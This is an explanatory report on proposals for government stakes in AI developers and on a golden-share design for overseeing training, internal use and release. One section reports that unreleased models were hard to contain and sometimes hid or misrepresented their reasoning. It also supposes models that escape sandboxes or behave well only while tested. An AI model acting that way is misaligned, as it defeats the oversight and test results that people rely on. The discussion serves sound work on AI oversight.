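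## What state stakes and board seats have been proposed for AI developers?

In 2026 OpenAI discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares, and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would put half of every large American AI company into a public fund. Both proposals would distribute money, but the Sanders bill would also give a government commission half of the votes at each company and seats on its board. President Donald Trump has said he wants the public to have a stake but has published no plan. By early December no AGI developer had announced a deal to give the government shares.

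### OpenAI's offer of 5%

In April, OpenAI's policy paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen, including people with no investments, a stake in the growth that AI brings. American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, cites reports that OpenAI could donate its own shares to start the fund. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been privately suggesting a government stake to officials well before Sanders announced his bill.

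The Financial Times reported the 5% figure on 2 July. According to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026), each leading American AI company would put 5% of its shares into a single government vehicle. The vehicle might resemble the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, so a 5% stake was worth about $42.6 billion, or roughly $125 for each American.

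The published accounts mention neither voting rights nor a board seat. Ordinary shares usually carry votes, so a final agreement would have to specify whether the government could vote its shares. The talks were "very preliminary", according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Some investors told Axios the offer looked like a publicity stunt or an attempt to win favour with the administration.

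### What Trump has said

On 5 June Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in AI companies and make the public partners "in this revolution". Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* reported that he also spoke that month of arrangements in which "pieces could be given to the American public". He seems to want companies to do this voluntarily, whereas Sanders would compel them.

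Fortune (2026) reported in mid-June that the White House had not said how large a stake it wanted or how it would use it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured putting the shares in a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children. The choice affects control as well as money, because a fund could vote all its shares together, which would be very hard to do across millions of separate accounts. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) found that the administration had still released no details as of July.

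### Anthropic keeps its 5% in-house

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had earlier proposed national wealth funds with stakes in AI, partly to "shape the sector's behavior". This went further than OpenAI's proposal, which was mainly about sharing gains. But in a June essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, emphasized taxing AI companies or capital gains more, to support people who lose work. In early July, a source told Reuters that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

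In October Anthropic announced that it was giving shares to its own Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the fund received 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, worth about $74 billion on 23 November. Anthropic's board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% from a set baseline. The fund is a wholly owned subsidiary, so these shares give the government no say in the company. Anthropic has promised more detail on how it will govern the fund.

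Other gifts have gone to individuals. On 25 November SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, promised one share to every active Trump Account, and Musk promised to match the gift (Sinkewicz, *Elon Musk, SpaceX pledge major stock donations to active Trump Accounts*, 2026). Five days earlier, Bessent had said that an Anthropic founder would also make a large gift to the accounts (Reuters, *Anthropic founder to make large gift to Trump accounts, Bessent says*, 2026). If companies can satisfy the public demand for a share of AI's wealth this way, they have less reason to offer the government anything that would give it power over them.

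### What the Sanders bill would do

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 18 June. It covers any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or "AI services". The last category means developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. The bill would therefore cover chip makers and robot manufacturers as well as AGI developers. It would not cover a well-funded laboratory with no sales, however powerful its models.

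A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI work. Alphabet, for example, would have to split its AI business from the rest of Google. The bill's Senate text also bars any entity "engaged in any business other than" AI from holding the separated company. Read literally, this could force out ordinary corporate investors, though Sanders may have meant to exclude only parent companies.

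Each company would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, whatever its charter says about issuing them. The bill requires the Treasury to hold 50% of the company immediately after the payment. Suppose a company has 100 shares:

| New shares for the Treasury | Total shares | Treasury's stake |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | 33.3% |
| 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 150 | 250 | 60% |

The bill therefore requires 100 new shares. The sponsors' own summary describes the tax as "50% of all outstanding equity interests", which could easily be misread as requiring only 50. An investor who owned 10 of the original 100 shares would go from 10% of the company to 5%. The last row shows the penalty for underpaying, which would raise the Treasury's stake to 60%.

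The Treasury would also get a matching share for every share the company issued later, including those it gave to employees. If the company in the example sold 10 more shares to an investor, it would have to give the Treasury 10 for free. The Treasury would keep its half, and the private owners would bear all the dilution. This could matter a lot to AI developers, which raise enormous sums and pay many of their staff in shares.

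### Half the votes could mean the whole board

A new body, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would vote the shares. The president would appoint its seven members, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to the same party. They would serve five-year terms, and they could not own shares in the companies or work for them for five years afterwards. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but the Supreme Court has narrowed such protections since 2020.

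The Treasury would receive half of each class of share, so a founder couldn't keep control through a class with extra votes. With half of the votes, the commission could block any resolution that needed a majority. It could also pass one unless every other shareholder voted against it, which rarely happens. If the commission voted 100 shares and the other shareholders voted 80 of their 100, the commission would have about 56% of the votes cast.

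In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders promised the government "equal representation" on each board. The bill would require the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow. Under the usual American voting rules, a shareholder who casts most of the votes can fill every seat, so the commission could often choose the whole board. Sanders may have intended to give the government only a veto, but this power would be much closer to control.

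The commission's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill would protect them from lawsuits for doing so, "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company". An appointee's duty to the company usually limits what the government can achieve through a board seat, and this protection would remove that limit. The bill has no guidance on how a director should choose when the goals conflict, for example if making a product safer would lead to job losses.

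The commission would publish its votes every quarter and a report on its boardroom work every year. That report would cover commissioners who serve on company boards, although another clause bars commissioners from serving on them.

### Would the money arrive?

Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that an annual payout of 5% would initially provide more than $1,000 for each American. A 5% payout from $7 trillion would be $350 billion, which is enough to cover that. But the early payments would probably be much smaller, because the bill does not let them force a sale of the fund's shares, and Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends. A company whose market value is 20 times its yearly profit would have to pay out its entire profit to provide a 5% dividend. OpenAI expected to lose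 $14 billion in 2026, according to figures Lichtenberg cites.

Sanders's office also argues that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would have spent nothing on the shares, but the fund would lose value too, and payments to the public would shrink.

Roll Call described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It will lapse in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies or their shareholders might challenge such a law as unconstitutional, presumably by arguing that it takes their property without compensation.

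### Separating money from control

In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, Wu (2026) asks which forms of ownership redistribute AI's gains and which strengthen public oversight. The proposals look very different when judged separately on redistribution and oversight.

| Proposal | What it redistributes | What oversight it adds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 5% from each leading company | 5% of the companies' value | None announced |
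| Trump's partnerships | Not specified | Not specified |
| Sanders bill | Half of each covered company | Half of the votes, and directors with public goals |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 5% of Anthropic, possibly more later | None for the government |
| SpaceX's gift to Trump Accounts | Shares for individual children | Almost none, because the votes are scattered |
| Higher taxes on AI companies or capital gains | Part of the profits or investment gains | None |

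A golden share would give the public a veto but no money, the reverse of most of these proposals. The government could also combine a tax with safety laws, without owning any shares. Anyone who defends a public stake as a safety measure therefore needs to explain what the shares would add.

### Would the government go easy on companies it owns?

A government that profits from an AI company might hesitate to restrict its products. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give Washington a reason to help the company grow.

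A government that both regulates an AI developer and owns shares in it could quickly face a conflict of interest. By early July, the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, according to NBC Palm Springs. If the government had owned 5% of OpenAI, that request might have lowered the value of its own shares.

One reply is that the government already profits from successful companies. It takes 21% of most corporate profits in tax, and a 5% stake would add only about 4% of pre-tax profits. Under the Sanders bill, though, the government's total share would rise to about 60%. Unlike tax revenue, share prices also respond at once to news about a product launch, so officials would see the same day how much a strict decision had reduced the value of the government's stake.

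Giving the shares to a body with no regulatory role, as the OECD recommends for state-owned companies, would help. The current administration has not kept ownership and regulation separate. The Commerce Department holds the government's Intel shares, and in June it imposed and then lifted export controls on two of Anthropic's most advanced models. If OpenAI were the only company to give up shares, the government would also have a reason to favour it over its rivals. A 5% stake in every leading company would remove most of that bias, but the government could still want to protect all of them from newcomers.

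A government that partly owns an AI company has a conflict of interest in regulating it, but nobody yet has evidence of how the US government would regulate such a company. At US Steel, the government put jobs ahead of the company's commercial plans, so officials don't always try to maximise profit and may care more about votes than share prices.

### Could the government misuse its power?

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked Sanders's plan within days of its announcement. He wrote that nationalising AI would speed up the "corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward" and warned that America could end up with a Chinese-style social credit system. Trump endorsed public stakes a few hours later.

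R Street, a free-market think tank, adds that people increasingly form their beliefs from text and advice that AI companies produce. A government with power over such a company could influence the answers the public gets from its models. The Chinese state's veto over some content at Weibo is a precedent, though China has far weaker legal protection for speech.

This objection is much stronger against the Sanders bill than against a 5% stake without votes. A commission that can replace the board could, in principle, change how a chatbot answers political questions. The fixed terms, published votes and party limit would make this harder. However, the leaders of the majorities in Congress would draw up all the lists of candidates, so one party could strongly influence who is chosen.

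The government would also have directors at competing companies. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* questions whether the bill's ban on coordination would work, since these directors would all have the same goals and could vote the same way without exchanging messages.

The best reply to Sacks is that the government can already put heavy pressure on AI companies. It used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models without owning any shares in the company. But export controls are public legal acts that a company can dispute, while a government-appointed director can quietly object in a board meeting. Ownership would give the government a less visible way to apply pressure, which is a reason to limit what it can use its stake for.

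### Does state ownership slow innovation?

R Street argues that state ownership reliably produces stagnation, and gives three examples. None of them supports such a strong claim.

It blames the German state's stake in Deutsche Telekom for the country's slow broadband, and contrasts Germany with Scandinavia. But the Norwegian state owned most of Telenor, Norway's largest telecoms company, so state ownership alone can't explain the difference. Deutsche Telekom also had an old copper network to protect, as many private telephone companies did.

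R Street admits that Airbus has had mixed results. It blames the A380 crisis on the company's political structure, but national rivalry probably contributed more to the slow response than to the delay itself. At Renault, the French state fought over voting rights, not technology. It used ordinary shares, although R Street calls them a golden share.

The argument is more persuasive when it concerns AI itself. Developers compete for scarce staff and change their products quickly, so a slow or cautious shareholder could do more damage than it would at a steelmaker. The Sanders bill would also make it more expensive to raise money and pay employees in shares. A passive 5% stake would have little of either effect.

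Evidence from China suggests that state money doesn't necessarily drive private investors away. In a study cited by the Congressional Research Service, 71% of Chinese AI firms with both government and private venture capital had received the government money first. The study can't show that the state helped them, because officials may have picked firms that investors would have liked anyway.

People also disagree about whether slower progress would be bad. For Sanders, it is partly the purpose of the bill, because he wants the public to be able to slow AI down. Someone who thinks the main danger is losing a race with China will see the delay as a serious drawback.

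### A small stake does little for safety

Five percent of the votes would not let the government block a new model. Shareholders don't normally vote on what a company trains or releases, and other investors could easily outvote the government on the matters they do vote on. Even the government's larger stake in Intel did not include a board seat.

Axios could identify little that a 5% stake would accomplish beyond bringing the government closer to the company. Supporters could cite that closeness as a benefit, but it is as likely to help the company influence the government as the reverse. A contract could add information rights or a veto, which the stake alone would not provide.

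Altman wrote that week that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules". On that view, which is coherent, legislation should handle safety and the stake is only a way to share money. Sanders told reporters he wanted to go further and let the public "stand up and say no". His bill would do that, but only by giving the commission enough power to run the companies too.

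## How could states hold reserved powers over an AGI developer?

A golden share in an AGI developer could give a state powers over what the company trains, uses and releases, as well as who owns it. No government has such a share. The design below takes its rules on ownership and relocation from existing arrangements, but most of its rules on dangerous models are new. It would work well against a foreign takeover and fairly well against a dangerous internal model. It would do much less to stop a government that wanted to use the model for its own political ends, especially if that government held the share.

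### Seven decisions that need consent

Suppose a private American company trying to build AGI agrees to issue a golden share in return for something it needs, such as federal contracts or help with its electricity supply. Its charter lists seven reserved matters. Model weights, in the third row, are the files that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model.

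| Reserved matter | Trigger | What the state receives | Deadline, and effect of silence | Who reviews a refusal | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of control | Anyone, alone or with others, would pass 15% of the votes or could choose most directors | Ultimate owners, funding and side agreements | 30 working days; silence is consent | Ordinary courts | Borrowed: BAE, Airbus and the British screening act |
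| Relocation | Moving the headquarters, legal home or main research team abroad | The plan, and which people and equipment would move | 30 working days; silence is consent | Ordinary courts | Borrowed: US Steel and Airbus's German agreement |
| Transfer of weights | Copying them to a person or site not on an approved list | Recipient, purpose and security measures | 10 working days; silence sends it to the panel | Expert panel | Partly borrowed: Rolls-Royce's nuclear assets |
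| Large training run | A planned run above 10²⁷ computing operations | Size, purpose, and safety and security plans | 15 working days; silence is consent | Expert panel | New; the figure is Forethought's |
| Internal use | A model passes a danger threshold and the company wants to use it outside closed tests | Full test results, incident records and access to the model | 10 working days; silence sends it to the panel | Expert panel | New |
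| Release | The same threshold, before any customer gets the model | The same, plus the planned safeguards | 20 working days; silence sends it to the panel | Expert panel | New |
| Weaker safety rules | Raising a threshold, dropping a test or lifting a limit on use, even for one customer | Old and new wording, the reasons and who asked | 20 working days; silence sends it to the panel | Expert panel | Partly borrowed: vetoes over changes to articles |

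The entries marked "new" are inferences about what might work, and no earlier case supports their exact deadlines.

If the state doesn't respond to a request, the company may proceed where the state could repair a mistake later, as with a training run, which can be stopped halfway. The company must wait for approval of riskier decisions, such as releasing model weights, which nobody can recall once they have reached the internet. Because the state might be tempted to block a release by not responding, such a request goes automatically to a panel of judges and security-cleared experts if it is unanswered, and the panel has 10 working days to decide.

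The holder must give reasons that a court or panel can check, as in the Belgian gas scheme. To refuse consent, the holder must name a danger listed in the charter, and any condition it sets must address that danger. The company never needs consent to switch a model off or tighten its own rules.

The charter alone would enforce the last five matters weakly, because a holder who discovered a breach later could only sue. A statute could add inspectors and fines, but in the United States it might conflict with the right to free speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They regard limits on releasing a model openly, or on offering it online, as a prior restraint (a requirement for official permission before speaking), which American courts rarely accept. A company that had agreed to the limits in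 its charter would have a weaker case against them, though courts also restrict which rights a government can ask people to give up in return for a benefit.

### What the holder needs to know

A state can't veto the internal use of a model it doesn't know exists. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, recently had unusually good access to Anthropic, where it spent more than eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data.

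Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's published report. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is reasonable, since a detailed account of how to improve models faster would be useful to every rival. But a state that has to decide within days needs the complete evidence, and it can publish a summary that says what it has left out.

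Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 also had a public and a private version, which Brinsa compares in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The public version put the acceleration from AI at "not yet" a factor of two. The private one gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

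Honest experts can disagree about whether a model has passed a threshold, so the company's opinion shouldn't be the only trigger. In this design, outside testers with permanent access can also declare that a model has passed one. They need to be in place before the time limit starts. METR's study took about 27 person-weeks, which in theory is two weeks' work for fifteen people, but a team that arrived on the first day would spend much of that time learning how the company works.

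The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposed regulatory framework and concluded that most of the measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessment bodies it relied on did not yet exist. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that regulation should cover all of a developer's activities, including how it protects secret algorithms and watches for sabotage by insiders. This supports reviewing internal use as well as finished products.

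Governments should also publish the kinds of danger they are looking for, because companies can't plan around rules they aren't allowed to read. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* contrasts two approaches. A US executive order of June 2026 calls for voluntary previews of models above a classified threshold, so outsiders can't tell which models qualify. The EU's AI Office can demand information and evaluate models under published law. Some test details still have to stay secret because they could help someone build a weapon.

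### First test: a foreign bid

If a foreign state fund offers to buy 30% of the developer, its stake would pass the 15% threshold, so the company must ask the holder of the golden share for consent and disclose who is behind the fund. The holder can refuse, or agree on condition that the fund gets no board seat and no access to the model weights. If the fund instead splits the purchase among three friendly investors with 10% each, the rule on acting together still applies.

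The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) could already exercise most of these powers. The golden share adds protection against an unsuitable American buyer, and its clauses on weights and relocation would still apply years after the purchase. The main gap is that a rival could hire the developer's best researchers without the government's consent, because no shares or weights would change hands.

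### Second test: a dangerous model that nobody releases

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or produced a misleading account of it. Employees were debating whether to keep future models internal or stop training new ones.

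A special share like BAE's would be useless against a model that the developer uses only internally, yet such a model can still do damage. It might write the company's software, use its passwords and help to train its successor. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Suppose testers find that a new model can break out of its sandbox, the closed environment where the company tests it. The company may keep studying the model there but may not give it to its engineers. The holder has 10 working days to refuse, agree, or set conditions, such as keeping the model away from the systems that train other models. If the holder doesn't answer, the panel has another 10 working days, so the company gets a first decision within about four weeks.

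If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, a four-week delay now loses as much progress as an eight-week delay did then. Managers might therefore be tempted to postpone the test that starts the four-week period, so the charter should require tests at fixed points in every large training run. The charter offers less protection against a model that detects a test and behaves well until it ends.

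### Third test: a government that wants the model for itself

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how a government can press a developer to remove restrictions rather than add them. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

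The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

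Two courts reached different results under different laws. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. It noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security days before calling it a danger. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a separate designation under a 2018 procurement law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority considered Anthropic's motives irrelevant. The company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions indefinitely. The dissenting judge warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

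Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expected the court to agree.

The government has a serious argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, says the California judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Commanders do need to know that their software will work, and voters elect governments, not AI companies, to make military policy. But the court found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual. The company could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. The Pentagon was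 also free to choose another supplier.

Suppose a president asks the hypothetical developer to lift its ban on mass surveillance shortly before an election. Lifting the ban, even for one customer, is a reserved matter. If the president holds the golden share, as Trump does at US Steel, he can approve his own request. If an independent agency holds it, managers can truthfully say that they cannot agree without the agency's consent.

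A golden share can't protect a developer against other forms of pressure from the president, such as export controls or the loss of federal contracts. According to RUSI, the export controls on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 barred only foreign nationals, but the company suspended access for every customer because blocking only foreign nationals was so difficult.

An independent holder is also a democratic problem because it could stop an elected government from using a model lawfully just because a company once wrote a restriction into its rules. Congress should be able to override the agency, but only by passing a law, so that the government has to argue for the surveillance in public.

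### Who should hold the share?

Even if democratic governments should set the rules for AI, as OpenAI accepts, they could give the share to quite different public bodies.

| Holder | Main advantage | Main danger | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | Acts quickly and sees secret intelligence | Is also a customer, and can trade consent for favours | Foreign bids and relocation |
| Independent agency | Can build up technical staff and keep them after an election | May grow too close to the industry, or lose its independence | Training, internal use, release and safety rules |
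| Legislature-backed body | Answers to more than one party | Slow, and may lack expertise | Choosing the agency's leaders and checking its record |
| Several states | No single government can misuse the power | Delay, leaks and national rivalry | Publishing weights or sending them abroad |

The American constitution rules out the simplest legislative version, a veto held by legislators themselves. In 1991 the Supreme Court struck down a board of nine members of Congress that could veto decisions by the authority running Washington's airports. Congress could still create an agency, confirm its leaders and read its reports, but those leaders would have the same weak protection against dismissal as the commissioners in the Sanders bill.

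Dividing the powers seems best. The president would decide on ownership and relocation, where the national security concerns are familiar and a mistake is less likely to be catastrophic. The agency would decide the other five matters. Allied governments would join the agency only for decisions to publish weights or send them abroad, because nobody can reverse those decisions and they could affect allied citizens just as much.

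### How many states should it take to block a decision?

Suppose three states vote, and each wrongly blocks 10% of good decisions and fails to block 20% of bad ones. These rates are only illustrative. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so one state's error doesn't make another's more likely.

If any one of the three states can block a decision, a good decision goes through only if all three allow it. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so the states wrongly block 27.1% of good decisions. A bad decision goes through only if all three fail to block it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of the time.

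Under majority rule, the three states get a decision wrong only if at least two of them make the same mistake. For good decisions, the chance of this is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 for exactly two, plus 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 for all three, which comes to 2.8%. The same calculation for bad decisions gives 10.4%.

| Who can block | Good decisions wrongly blocked | Bad decisions missed |
|---|---|---|
| One state, deciding alone | 10% | 20% |
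| Any one of three | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| Only all three together | 0.1% | 48.8% |

Majority rule beats a single state on both counts. Whether giving each state a veto is better still depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose one proposal in ten is bad. Out of 1,000 proposals, individual vetoes would stop about 10 more bad ones than majority rule, but would also block about 219 more good ones. That is worthwhile only if letting through a bad proposal does at least 23 times as much harm as blocking a good one. This might well be true of publishing the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but it probably isn't true of starting a training run that the company can stop later.

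Assuming that the states err independently is optimistic, because allies may all rely on the same test report. Suppose that in half of all cases the three states follow one shared assessment, with the same error rates as a single state. Individual vetoes would then miss 10.4% of bad decisions instead of 0.8%, and majority rule would miss 15.2%. Adding states improves safety much less unless they have their own testers. The calculation also assumes that every error is honest, but a government might block a good model because its own companies are behind.

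### Bostrom's investors and Forethought's joint project

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a model in which private companies build AGI and people and governments all over the world can invest. Influence would be spread mainly through share ownership. Different classes of share might carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes, and each country would be limited to perhaps 20%. The host government could still block unsafe products or halt development under ordinary law, but would promise not to nationalise the company or impose special punitive taxes on it.

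Investors in such a company would worry about a host state with vague powers, so a short list of reserved matters might suit Bostrom's model better than wide discretion. The state would have to give reasons for using these powers, and courts could review its decisions. Bostrom doubts that ordinary regulation could keep pace with very fast progress. He suggests placing officials inside the company, setting up a permanent oversight board, or holding regular meetings with a government task force. The resident testers in the design above would serve a similar purpose.

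Bostrom also describes a kill switch that several countries could share. Each country regularly sends the data centres messages signed with its key, and the data centres keep running only while enough messages arrive. If there are three countries and the minimum is two messages, stopping the computers takes two countries, which is the majority rule in the table. He intends this to protect foreign investors if the United States tries to seize the company, but the same switch could stop a dangerous model.

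*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, goes much further. It proposes a joint project modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite consortium. The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members could train a model above 10²⁷ operations outside the project only if the project approved and the training didn't give the model the ability to meaningfully automate AI research.

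The United States would have 52% of the votes and the other eight founders 15% between them. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The United States could block any of these, because everyone else together would have only 48%.

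The United States could have more voting power than its 52% of the equity, because companies may buy some of the remaining equity but get no votes. If they bought all 23% of the equity on general sale, and the project counted only shares that carry votes, the United States would have 52 out of 77, or 67.5%. It would then meet the two-thirds requirement by itself, and only the need for five other founders would restrain it. A treaty could prevent this by fixing the American vote at 52%.

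The note also proposes dividing encrypted weights among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them, and giving every founder's leaders access to kill switches. If any one of nine states could block ordinary decisions, and each had the 10% error rate used above, they would wrongly block 61% of good ones. A switch that one state can use alone is therefore suitable only for emergencies.

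Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) favours governments over a private developer because company boards were not designed to control political power, and a chief executive with a sufficiently capable AGI might outwit or ignore the board. A golden share would have the same weakness, since it works only while courts can make managers obey. The note also predicts that a government will eventually take over a private project, perhaps in a hurry, which is a good reason to agree on reserved powers early. It recommends a temporary arrangement that members renegotiate later, and a golden share could similarly have a fixed review date.

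A golden share needs only one willing company and one government, so it could be in place years before a treaty. Forethought's project would be much harder to set up, but it would also restrain other developers in its member states.

### What a veto cannot do

The holder of a veto can keep a dangerous model in closed tests until the company fixes it, but can't order managers to do safety research, hire more safety staff or solve the problem in a particular way. A fix may not exist, since Mills reports that researchers have not found a technical solution for controlling the most advanced models. A government that wants particular work done has to pay for it or require it by law.

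A golden share also gives its holder no power over people outside the company who have copies of the weights. Just Security points out that once a company releases its weights, nobody can withdraw the model. The same is true if a spy steals them. The clause on transfers can still reduce the number of copies and require better security.

One company's charter does not bind its competitors. If a careful developer waits four weeks for consent while its rivals carry on, a less careful one may take the lead. Congress could impose the same terms on every American developer, but foreign companies would not be bound by them. Bostrom expects that countries such as China might continue their own projects even if they owned shares in an American one. A golden share in a single company would therefore be most useful if that company were far enough ahead to keep its lead despite the delays.
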